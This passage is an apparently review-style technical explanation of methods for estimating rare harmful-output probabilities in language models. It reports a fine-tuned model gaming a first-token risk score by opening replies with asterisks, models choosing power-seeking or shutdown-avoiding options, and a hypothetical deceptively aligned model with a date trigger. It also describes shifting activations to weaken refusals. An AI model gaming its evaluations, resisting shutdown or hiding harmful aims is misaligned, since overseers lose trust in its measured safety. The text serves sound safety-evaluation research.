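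Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with real outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 10,000 prompts per substance, sampled 100 outputs for each prompt, and counted an output as a failure if it contained the keyword. If fewer than ten prompts produced a failure, they took 500 outputs per prompt, since a prompt with no failures has an estimated p of 0 and no finite ψ. They excluded substances for which the first 100 prompts included one with p of 0.5 or more.

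Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability from the test as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. In cases where no test prompt reached a probability of 0.5 but a deployment prompt did, the forecast predicted that one would 75% of the time.

That is much better than the 1.7 for fixed sentences, but the range of possible errors was also much smaller. With 100 outputs per prompt, the lowest non-zero estimate is 0.01, so two non-zero estimates can't differ by more than a factor of 100. A keyword may also appear in an answer that gives no usable instructions.

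Sampling noise can also inflate the estimated worst-query risk. Suppose all 10,000 prompts had a true elicitation probability of 0.01. With 100 outputs each, the prompt with the most failures would typically fail six or seven times, so the estimated risk would be six or seven times too high. The fit uses only the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be inflated. Jones and colleagues measured the deployment prompts with the same number of outputs, so their comparison cannot fully reveal this error. A tester could reduce it by drawing new outputs for the ten highest-scoring prompts before fitting the line.

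### Forecasts for misaligned choices

The other main experiment did not involve an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education, with varying tones and levels of detail. Using these prompts, they put 107 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

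Forecasts of worst-query risk made by fitting the tail were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

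### Why would the tail be straight?

Extreme value theory allows any value of ξ. Jones and colleagues justify ξ = 0 by analogy with the scaling laws of training. In training, a language model's error is the negative log-probability of the correct text, and the logarithm of the average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, and the matching quantity is −ln p for the harmful text. If it follows the same law, ln(−ln p) for the worst prompt falls linearly with ln n, as the method requires.

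The analogy gives a reason to try the ψ scale, but it doesn't establish that the line is straight. Training changes the network step by step to reduce the error, but here the network stays fixed and the prompts are independent draws. How fast the maximum grows therefore depends entirely on the distribution of prompts, and a different prompt writer could produce a different tail for the same model.

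The comparison with the log-normal fit does not test ξ = 0 either, because a normal distribution for ψ also has a limiting ξ of 0. The two methods differ mainly in whether they fit the highest ten scores or all of them. The paper does not compare them with a generalized Pareto fit that estimates ξ from the data.

Ten scores would give a very poor estimate of ξ. Its standard error, (1 + ξ)/√k, is about 0.32 at ξ = 0, so values between −0.6 and 0.6 would be hard to rule out. In the worked example, a tail with ξ = 0.3 through the same two points gives a forecast of 0.44 for 100,000 prompts, and one with ξ = −0.3 gives 0.001. The straight line, which fixes ξ at 0, gives a single forecast of 0.017, but the uncertainty about ξ remains. Even 100 exceedances were too few in Zhou's pilot study.

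Jones and colleagues report no confidence intervals and list them as future work. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis indicates how wide they should be even if the line is exactly straight. With ten scores from 44 test prompts and a deployment of 891 prompts, the root-mean-square error is about 3.2σ. In the example, σ is 0.18, so an error of that size would lower a forecast of 0.017 to about 0.0007 or raise it to about 0.1. The real range would be wider, because the example extrapolates by a factor of 100 rather than 20. Some of this error is unavoidable because the worst deployment prompt is random. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that no similar forecast from the same ten scores could cut the mean squared error by more than about half.

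They also explain much of the tendency to overestimate. The method treats the highest of m test scores as a one-in-(m + 1) event, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too fast. Fitting ln S against ψ, instead of ψ against ln S, makes it rise even faster. If the tail is exactly exponential, the forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is, on average, the correct value for a deployment 460 times the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias exactly but do not reduce the scatter.

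Using more than ten scores lowers the threshold, which reduces the scatter but can add bias. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 500 scores instead of 10, the average overestimate grew from 1.1σ to 6.7σ for a score based on how improbable the replies were. When the score was reply length, the average error went from positive to negative, as their theory predicts for a straight tail.

The longest extrapolation in the worst-query experiments was from 100 prompts to 90,000. For aggregate risk, the deployments went up to 500,000 prompts, drawn with repeats from the same 100,000. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six factors of ten, compared with two or three in their tests, so any bend in the tail could affect the forecast over at least twice the distance.

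### Later tests on other prompts

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast in 2026. They estimated elicitation probabilities for 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, kept 30% as the test and predicted the worst-query risk among the rest. They did not fit a line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is

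1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the actual values. But the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test, and most of the 309 original requests probably had paraphrases in both. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest probability in the test, so it can't forecast a prompt worse than those already tested. The comparison therefore checks the estimated probabilities but gives little evidence about whether the tail stays straight.

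Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail forecast on real users' messages to a chatbot. It underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 246 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The shortfall did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. It was a factor of 55 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, and it ranged from 8 to 46 across the Qwen3 models without following their size.

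The forecast can be too low or too high depending on the size of the test. In a separate analysis with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum kept the deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the score flattens out near an upper limit that only the largest samples approach. A correction based on one test size may therefore be wrong at another.

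The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they differ. In a game where a model must protect a password, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 squared orders of magnitude. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would create a more serious mismatch.

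### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum mainly propose changing the model so that the forecast works. At each step of fine-tuning, they split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared difference. They draw a new split each time because the model learned to fit the particular prompts when the split was fixed.

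Without safeguards, this training can make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one such run with a fixed split, the squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a prompt's risk score, and it penalises changes to the model's other behaviour.

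With these constraints, training reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60 for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training the model directly to leak less, or recalibrating the forecast without changing the model, reduced the error by less than a factor of 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so a more accurate forecast of the remaining risk has little practical value in this game. The result is more useful as evidence that fine-tuning can change the shape of a tail.

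The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In a small simulated world where an agent must avoid traps, the method reduced the error 14-fold, while ordinary reward training reduced it 15-fold. After recalibration, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. In a first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model in the password game, the factor was only 1.44, partly because the model leaked the password so often that there were few rare failures to forecast. A later test used stronger instructions and new attacks, and excluded one type of prompt that kept causing leaks. The average factor was then at least 131 at all four model sizes tested.

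The first runs on real user messages went wrong, but the forecast error did not show it. The penalty for changing the model applied to the token that opens its hidden reasoning, while the risk score applied to the first token of the visible reply. The models learned to begin replies with asterisks, and in the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked, most replies contained little else. Such a model rarely starts a reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts for it are excellent. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

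A gentler version allows a score to rise back to its original value but not above it, and discourages the model from squeezing all the highest scores together. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the real messages. On the real messages, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered nearly all ordinary prompts normally. For the real messages, these runs used the highest 50 scores, because the scatter from using only ten would have hidden much of the improvement.

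Anyone who trains a model against a risk score should also check the model with a different measurement. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. The other two versions, one trained for predictability and one trained directly to leak less, did not leak it in any of their sampled replies.

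## Can a model be made to fail more often, and the result corrected?

The forecasts in the previous section start from the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts, which take many samples to measure by naive sampling. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing outputs from an altered copy of the model that fails more often and correcting the estimate for the change. The prompt stays fixed here and only the output is random, unlike in Wu and Hilton's version.

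### Reweighting the failures

Write p(o) for the probability that the original model produces output o, and q(o) for the probability that the altered copy does. The copy's distribution q is the proposal distribution. With B(o) as the judge's verdict, the elicitation probability is a sum over all possible outputs:

Σ p(o) × B(o) = Σ q(o) × [p(o)/q(o)] × B(o)

Multiplying and dividing by q(o) changes nothing, but the right-hand side is now an average over outputs of the altered copy. The tester can therefore draw n outputs from the copy and calculate

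estimate = (1/n) × [w(o₁)B(o₁) + … + w(oₙ)B(oₙ)], where w(o) = p(o)/q(o)

The ratio w(o) is the importance weight. Both models assign a probability to any finished text, token by token, so the tester can calculate the weight without knowing the elicitation probability. The estimate is exactly right on average, as long as the copy can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴. The tester alters the model so that half of its outputs fail, with every failing output exactly 5,000 times more likely than before. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. If 53 of 100 outputs fail, the estimate is

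53 × 0.0002 / 100 = 1.06 × 10⁻⁴

The relative standard error is 10%. Naive sampling would need a million outputs for the same precision, 10,000 times as many.

### What makes the variance explode

Real alterations don't multiply the probability of every failure by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show what this costs. If r is the share of the copy's outputs that fail, the square of the relative standard error is

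(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here D is the variance of the weights among failing outputs, divided by the square of their average. In the example, D is 0 because all the weights are equal, and r is 0.5, so the bracket equals 1. A stronger alteration usually raises r but can raise D much faster.

D is hard to keep small for language models because an output's weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.006.

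A copy of a model altered to fail often may still give poor estimates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran Angell and colleagues' method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt for which about 1.24 in 100,000 stories were toxic. The altered copy produced toxic stories 45% of the time. Over 40 runs with a budget of 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, three times the true value. By the usual formula, estimates from naive sampling with that budget would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

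### How an estimate can look stable and be far too low

Suppose the model can fail on a prompt in two ways. With probability 10⁻⁶ it answers the dangerous question straight away, and with probability 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ it refuses first and then answers anyway, so the total probability of failure is again 10⁻⁴. A tester makes a copy that hardly ever refuses. The copy answers straight away half the time, but it refuses and then answers only once in 10,000 outputs.

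In a test of 1,000 outputs, about 500 are immediate answers, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If no other outputs fail, which happens in about 90% of tests, the estimate is close to 10⁻⁶ with an apparent relative error of only 3%, but the true probability is 100 times higher. Most of the remaining tests contain one output that refuses and then answers, and its weight of 0.99 raises the estimate to about ten times the true value. The estimates average to the true probability over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will usually get an estimate that is far too low.

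The variance here is about the same as for naive sampling, because the more important failure is no more common than before. But the tester is less likely to notice that the estimate is unreliable, because it looks precise and is based on 500 failures, whereas naive sampling would have found none.

Testers often check the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate the estimate. That check would not help here, because all 500 observed weights are equal, so the effective sample size among failures is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can look well behaved even when the copy badly covers the failures that the sample missed.

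Liu and colleagues produced this kind of error with a real model by changing the definition of failure. They built a proposal for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, and its estimate was within about 3% of the direct count. When they reused the same samples for a threshold of 3, the estimate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, 58% below the 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ from direct sampling. The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. A tester should therefore build a new proposal if the developer widens the definition of harm after a test.

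One precaution is to draw half of the outputs from the original model and half from the copy, and to use the average of the two distributions as q. No weight can then exceed 2, so the variance is never much more than twice that of naive sampling. This prevents the huge overestimates, but a test can still miss a type of failure that is rare in both models.

### An unsafe copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues first showed that a model can answer a request safely once but harmfully when sampled many times. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest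 of the five, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

Some of these answers may be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still get at least one flag on 63% of the requests. Olmo got at least one flag on only 17.9%, so the judge's error rate on Olmo's outputs is at most about 2 in 100,000 if errors are equally likely on every request. The judge's error rate could be higher for a model that writes differently.

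To make a copy of the model that fails more often, the tester first compares the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) on harmful and harmless examples. The tester then uses the difference to shift the activations while the copy generates text, which weakens its tendency to refuse. The tester can adjust the strength of the shift, and can also keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Every token after the switch contributes a ratio of exactly 1 to the weight, so only the opening of the answer adds variance.

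The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model, so all the weights would be equal and the estimate would have zero variance. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues search for the closest match among the available settings. They generate pilot outputs with randomly chosen settings on a tenth of the requests, and reweight the harmful ones to match their probabilities under the original model. They then choose the setting that makes those weighted outputs most probable, and use it for every request. Failures that do not appear in the pilot cannot affect this choice.

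With 1,000 outputs per request from the chosen copy, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 outputs of the original model. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), two faults that appear on innocent questions. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. These reductions are far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the ideal example, and they don't account for the pilot or the extra computation needed to score each output under both models.

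Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Type of request | Failure rate, 10,000 direct samples | Failure rate estimated with the altered copy | Failure rate of the copy itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
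| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, whereas a single run of naive sampling with 1,024 outputs would typically be off by 19%, 16% and 62%. But the copy hardly failed more often than the original (last column), and for two types of request it failed less often. Either the search for settings went wrong or these requests needed a different alteration. The comparison also comes from a paper that proposes a rival method. These results show that a tester should check whether the copy fails more often before trusting the estimate, but they don't refute the 10- to 20-fold saving.

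The method requires access to the model's weights, because the tester has to change its activations. Developers can use it on their own models and outsiders can use it on open-weight ones, but customers with access only to a public interface cannot. The estimate also depends on the judge's accuracy. The altered copy refuses less often than the original, so an ordinary refusal tends to have an importance weight above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 1,000 outputs, it adds more than 0.001 to the estimate, which is over ten times a true probability of 10⁻⁴. People should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest importance weights. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful outputs that the judge fails to recognise.

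### Rewording, and values that nobody has checked

Estimates that need less compute make it practical to compare many wordings of the same request. The rewrites from Angell and colleagues, discussed earlier, often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst of 25 rewrites. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45.

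The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so the rewrites were also tested by naive sampling, with 100 outputs for each of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewrite for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. This is strong evidence that the high estimates are not just noise.

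The very low estimates have no such support. Phi-4's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one original wording means one harmful answer in 200 billion. The reference sample of 10,000 outputs cannot measure a nonzero rate below 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out every request for which the reference was zero. A copy that misses the main way of failing would also produce a tiny estimate. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate of exactly 0 for the same wording is also unsupported, since it shows only that the test found no failures.

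These doubts matter less for the previous section's forecast of the worst unseen prompt, because that forecast depends mostly on the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, which are the easiest to check by direct sampling. Mistaking a probability of 10⁻⁷ for 10⁻¹² makes no difference when the model fails on another prompt a quarter of the time. The forecast would be less accurate only if the method gave a tiny estimate for a prompt that was actually dangerous.

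### Editing completions instead of altering the model

A tester can also keep the original model and select which of its outputs to develop further. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt a technique from statistical physics that does this. They give every output a score S and define a tilted distribution in which an output's probability is proportional to

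e^(tS) × p(o)

The tilt t sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. At t = 0.5, if one output scores four points higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e², or about 7.4.

To sample from this distribution, the tester starts with any completion, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If the score goes up, the tester keeps the new version. If it goes down, for example by four points at t = 0.5, the tester keeps the new version with probability e⁻², about 14%, and otherwise returns to the old one. After enough edits, the completions follow the tilted distribution. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the tester needs only an interface that can continue a partly written answer, not the weights or token probabilities.

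The formula gives each probability only up to an unknown constant, which differs from tilt to tilt, so one tilt is not enough. Samples from neighbouring tilts have some scores in common, and this overlap can be used to compare the tilts' constants. Dorman and colleagues used ten tilts in each direction, together with 200,000 ordinary samples, and solved for all the constants at once. If two neighbouring tilts barely overlap, their constants cannot be compared accurately, and the tail estimate becomes unreliable.

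*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using one prompt and 100-token completions. One score was a readability index, so the rare event was a children's story that is very hard to read. The comparison was 4.2 million completions drawn directly, which took about as many tokens as the edited ones. The edited completions covered the whole range, including many parts of the tail that had no direct samples. According to a lay summary of the paper, the rarest properties occur in about one in a hundred trillion samples (10⁻¹⁴), estimated from 8 million generations.

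The direct samples can't confirm a value that low. If an event never occurs in 4.2 million samples, we know only that its probability is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Dorman and colleagues therefore looked for signs of error within the method. When they doubled the number of edits, most estimates changed little, but some in the tail changed by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. They conclude that these are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Some changes were as large as the half-width of the 96% confidence interval, so the interval alone understates the error. They recommend running each series of edits for longer rather than adding more series.

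The edits can also get stuck. Strongly tilted runs often ended in text that repeated one syllable dozens of times, and any change lowered the score too much for the rule to accept it. The opening words rarely change, because changing them means discarding everything after them. If another kind of unreadable story needs a different opening, the method may never find it, and the estimate will then be too low.

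A yes-or-no verdict would not work as the score because it has no intermediate values to guide the edits. Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards a related quantity that varies by degree, such as the number of suspicious words. They did not test the method on harmful outputs.

Liu and colleagues also sample only from the original model. At set points during generation, they duplicate the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average even if they guess badly about which answers will fail, but its precision depends on those guesses. On the toxic stories, the best version needed about half as many samples as naive sampling, while a version that judged partial stories by their toxicity so far needed more than twice as many. The tester can reuse the samples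 if the definition of harm changes.

### Tests against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues had no true value to compare their estimates with, so they chose events whose probability they could calculate another way. One such event is a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. At each step, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it then picks another. They add up these probabilities until the token first appears, then average the sums over many ordinary outputs to get the probability of the event. For events with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, these reference values had relative errors of only about 1%.

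One proposed method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even with training included. The errors were still large. With 128 outputs per estimate from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of the estimates for a typical event with probability below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of 16 of the true value.

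These are the best-verified results for such small probabilities, but the task is easier than estimating harm because the training signal was the target token's own probability, and no single token marks a dangerous answer. The tests also included Dorman and colleagues' editing method, which found no failures for the events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Proven lower bounds

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the probability of a harmful answer instead of estimating it. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If a partial answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, and the judge finds it harmful, then the probability of a harmful answer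 is at least 10⁻⁴. A second harmful branch that doesn't overlap with the first and has probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ raises this lower bound to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The search first explores branches that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. The resemblance may be misleading, but that only wastes effort, since the sum counts only branches that the judge has found harmful. Further searching can raise the bound but never lower it. The bound holds with certainty, unlike the lower end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

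In the experiments, 1,000 tokens per test were enough to prove that the probability of failure was above zero in nearly every setting. For a request about the ingredients of an explosive, sampled at the standard temperature of 1, the lower bound was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 and 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.2-3B. Naive sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, and its 95% intervals were 0 to 0.26 for Phi-4 and 0 to 0.05 for Llama-3.2-3B. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen of Phi-4's answers.

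The proof's value also depends on how well the judge identifies harm. In this test, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, so a refusal that mentioned one would count too. The method assumes that a partial answer judged harmful will still be judged harmful whatever follows. This is always true for a list of forbidden words, but a judge based on meaning might classify the full answer as harmless if it ended by explaining why the instructions don't work.

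A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous. If the bound for a prompt is 10⁻⁴ and users send that prompt a million times, the developer should expect at least 100 failures. A low bound does not show that a model is safe, because failures may be rare or the search may have missed them. If Phi-4 failed at exactly its bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a billion such requests a day would produce about one failure every 120 years, but the proof does not rule out a failure rate of 1%.

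An upper bound would have to account for nearly all the outputs that the search did not reach. To prove that at most one answer in a million is harmful, a tester would have to show that answers making up 99.9999% of the probability are harmless. Suppose each answer involves only 30 choices between two equally likely continuations. There are then about a billion equally likely answers, and the tester would have to check all but about 1,000 of them. Finding a harmless opening doesn't shorten the work as finding a harmful one does, because the harm may come later.

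Importance sampling could give an upper bound from far fewer outputs if we could prove that an altered copy of the model makes every possible failure more likely by at least some known factor. If that factor were 1,000, n outputs from the copy without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 3/(1,000 × n) on the original model's failure probability, a thousand times tighter than the rule of three. None of the methods described here comes with such a proof, and the weights in a sample can't provide one because they cover only the failures the copy has already produced.

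## Can the model's internals reveal a probability that sampling cannot?

Importance sampling needs some failures to reweight. If nobody can find a prompt that makes the model fail, a tester who has the model's weights can use activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of failure from the model's activations on ordinary prompts.

Most research on this idea uses the setting that Wu and Hilton chose for low probability estimation, with random prompts, a model that always gives its most probable token, and a single token as the rare output. Given an input distribution D and a target token t, the task is to estimate

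P(M(x) = t), for a prompt x drawn from D,

where M(x) is the token that the model ranks highest. The target token is harmless. It stands in for a failure because a program can check for it exactly, and because researchers can find its true probability by brute force if the model is small enough.

### Why estimate a failure that nobody has found?

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Mark Xu explained the motive in the center's 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Developers often reduce rare failures by adversarial training, in which a team searches for prompts that cause failures and the developer trains the model until those prompts no longer cause them. This does not address failures that the team never finds.

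Xu was particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, where a model with harmful aims behaves well whenever it might be in training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model will probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act harmfully during a test. The chance of this may be far too small to observe, but Xu argues that it is still much larger than for a benign model, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. A rough estimate would then be enough to tell the two models apart.

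The essay also gives an example of how to estimate such a probability. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 quantities are all too large, and for each quantity the tester finds a feature of the network that makes it large. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The tester needs only enough data to measure 20 frequencies of 1%. But multiplying them assumes that the features are independent, and if all 20 were always active together, the true probability would be 1%.

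### Two methods that search for prompts

Wu and Hilton compared four methods, two that search for prompts and two that extrapolate. All four use the logits, which are the scores the network gives every token in its vocabulary before it outputs the highest-scoring one.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears at each position in the prompt. It relies on the gradient, which measures how much the target's logit would rise if the input at that position changed slightly. If pᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the new probability is proportional to

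pᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T)

Here sᵢ(v) is the token's estimated contribution to the target's logit, averaged over many prompts, and the temperature T sets how strongly the method favours tokens that raise that logit. At T = 1, the probability of a token that adds 2 to the target's logit grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to that of a token that adds nothing. The tester draws prompts from the new distribution, checks which produce the target, and reweights those as in the previous section.

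ITGIS samples each input token independently and assumes that the tokens' contributions add up. If the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token makes the target much more likely, so ITGIS has little basis for favoring some tokens over others.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it scores whole prompts. It draws a prompt x with probability proportional to

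p(x) × e^(L(x)/T)

where L(x) is the target's logit. Dorman and colleagues tilt the distribution of completions in the same way. Here the tester starts from a random prompt and keeps replacing single tokens, with a similar rule for accepting or rejecting each change. The price is that successive prompts are similar, so they carry less information than independent ones, and that the tester has to estimate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

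Both methods require the exact probability of each prompt under the input distribution, which is easy to calculate for artificial prompts but not for messages from real users. Both also return an estimate of zero if they find no prompt that produces the target.

### Two methods that extrapolate from ordinary prompts

The simpler extrapolation is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each ordinary prompt, the tester subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit. The difference is zero when the target has the highest logit. The tester then fits a normal distribution to the differences and calculates how much of it lies above zero.

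If the mean difference is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. If the standard deviation is 2.4 instead, zero is five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 times higher. A small misfit in the body of the distribution can therefore change the estimate greatly, and there is no particular reason for the differences to follow a normal distribution so far from the mean.

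Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the network's final activations and doesn't assume a particular curve. The tester runs the model on n random prompts and records the activations, which are 512 numbers per prompt in these models. Those numbers determine every logit, so the target has the highest logit whenever the activations fall in a certain region of a 512-dimensional space. If the target is rare, none of the recorded activations will be in that region.

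The tester next "whitens" the activations, which means shifting, rescaling and mixing the numbers until each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. In these new coordinates, the tester finds the point in the winning region that is closest to the centre and draws a line towards it from the centre. Each recorded activation u then splits into two parts,

u = a + b

where a is the part along that line and b is everything else.

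The tester extrapolates by combining the a of one prompt with the b of another. With n prompts, there are n² combinations a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾, and the estimate is the share of these that land in the winning region. From 2¹⁶ (65,536) prompts, the tester gets 2³² (about 4.3 billion) synthetic samples. For a given b, the target wins whenever a lies within some interval, so the tester can sort the values of a and count how many fall inside instead of checking each combination separately.

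Suppose the model outputs the target only when a is unusually large and b is of a suitable kind, and that each condition holds independently on one prompt in 10,000. The probability of the target is then 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.6 will have a large a and about 6.6 a suitable b, but the chance that at least one prompt has both is less than one in 1,000. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 6.6 × 6.6, or 43, produce the target, so the estimate is the correct 10⁻⁸.

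Suppose b is suitable on 10% of the prompts where a is large, rather than on one in 10,000. The true probability is then 10⁻⁵, but the estimate is still about 10⁻⁸, a thousand times too low. With 65,536 prompts, the target would appear only 0.66 times on average, so the tester could easily miss the error. Whitening does not prevent this, because it removes correlation but not dependence. For example, a standard normal variable z and its square are uncorrelated, even though z determines z².

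### The first comparison

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on their one-, two- and four-layer transformers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, random English tokens and random Spanish tokens. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens that had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in the reference run of 2³² prompts.

Each method was limited to 2¹⁶ model calls, 65,536 times fewer than the reference run. With naive sampling at that limit, a token of probability 10⁻⁷ would appear in fewer than one test in 100. When it did appear, the estimate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 150 times too high.

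To score the estimates they mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimating gives a larger loss than overestimating by the same factor. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

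The search methods often return zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates before scoring them. For each method, model and input distribution, they replaced every estimate z with az^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens. A positive b turns each zero into a small positive number. The adjustment also corrects a method's estimates if they are consistently too high or too low.

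After this adjustment, the two search methods performed best, followed by QLD, GLD, and naive sampling. ITGIS tended to do better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

### An output that no search can produce

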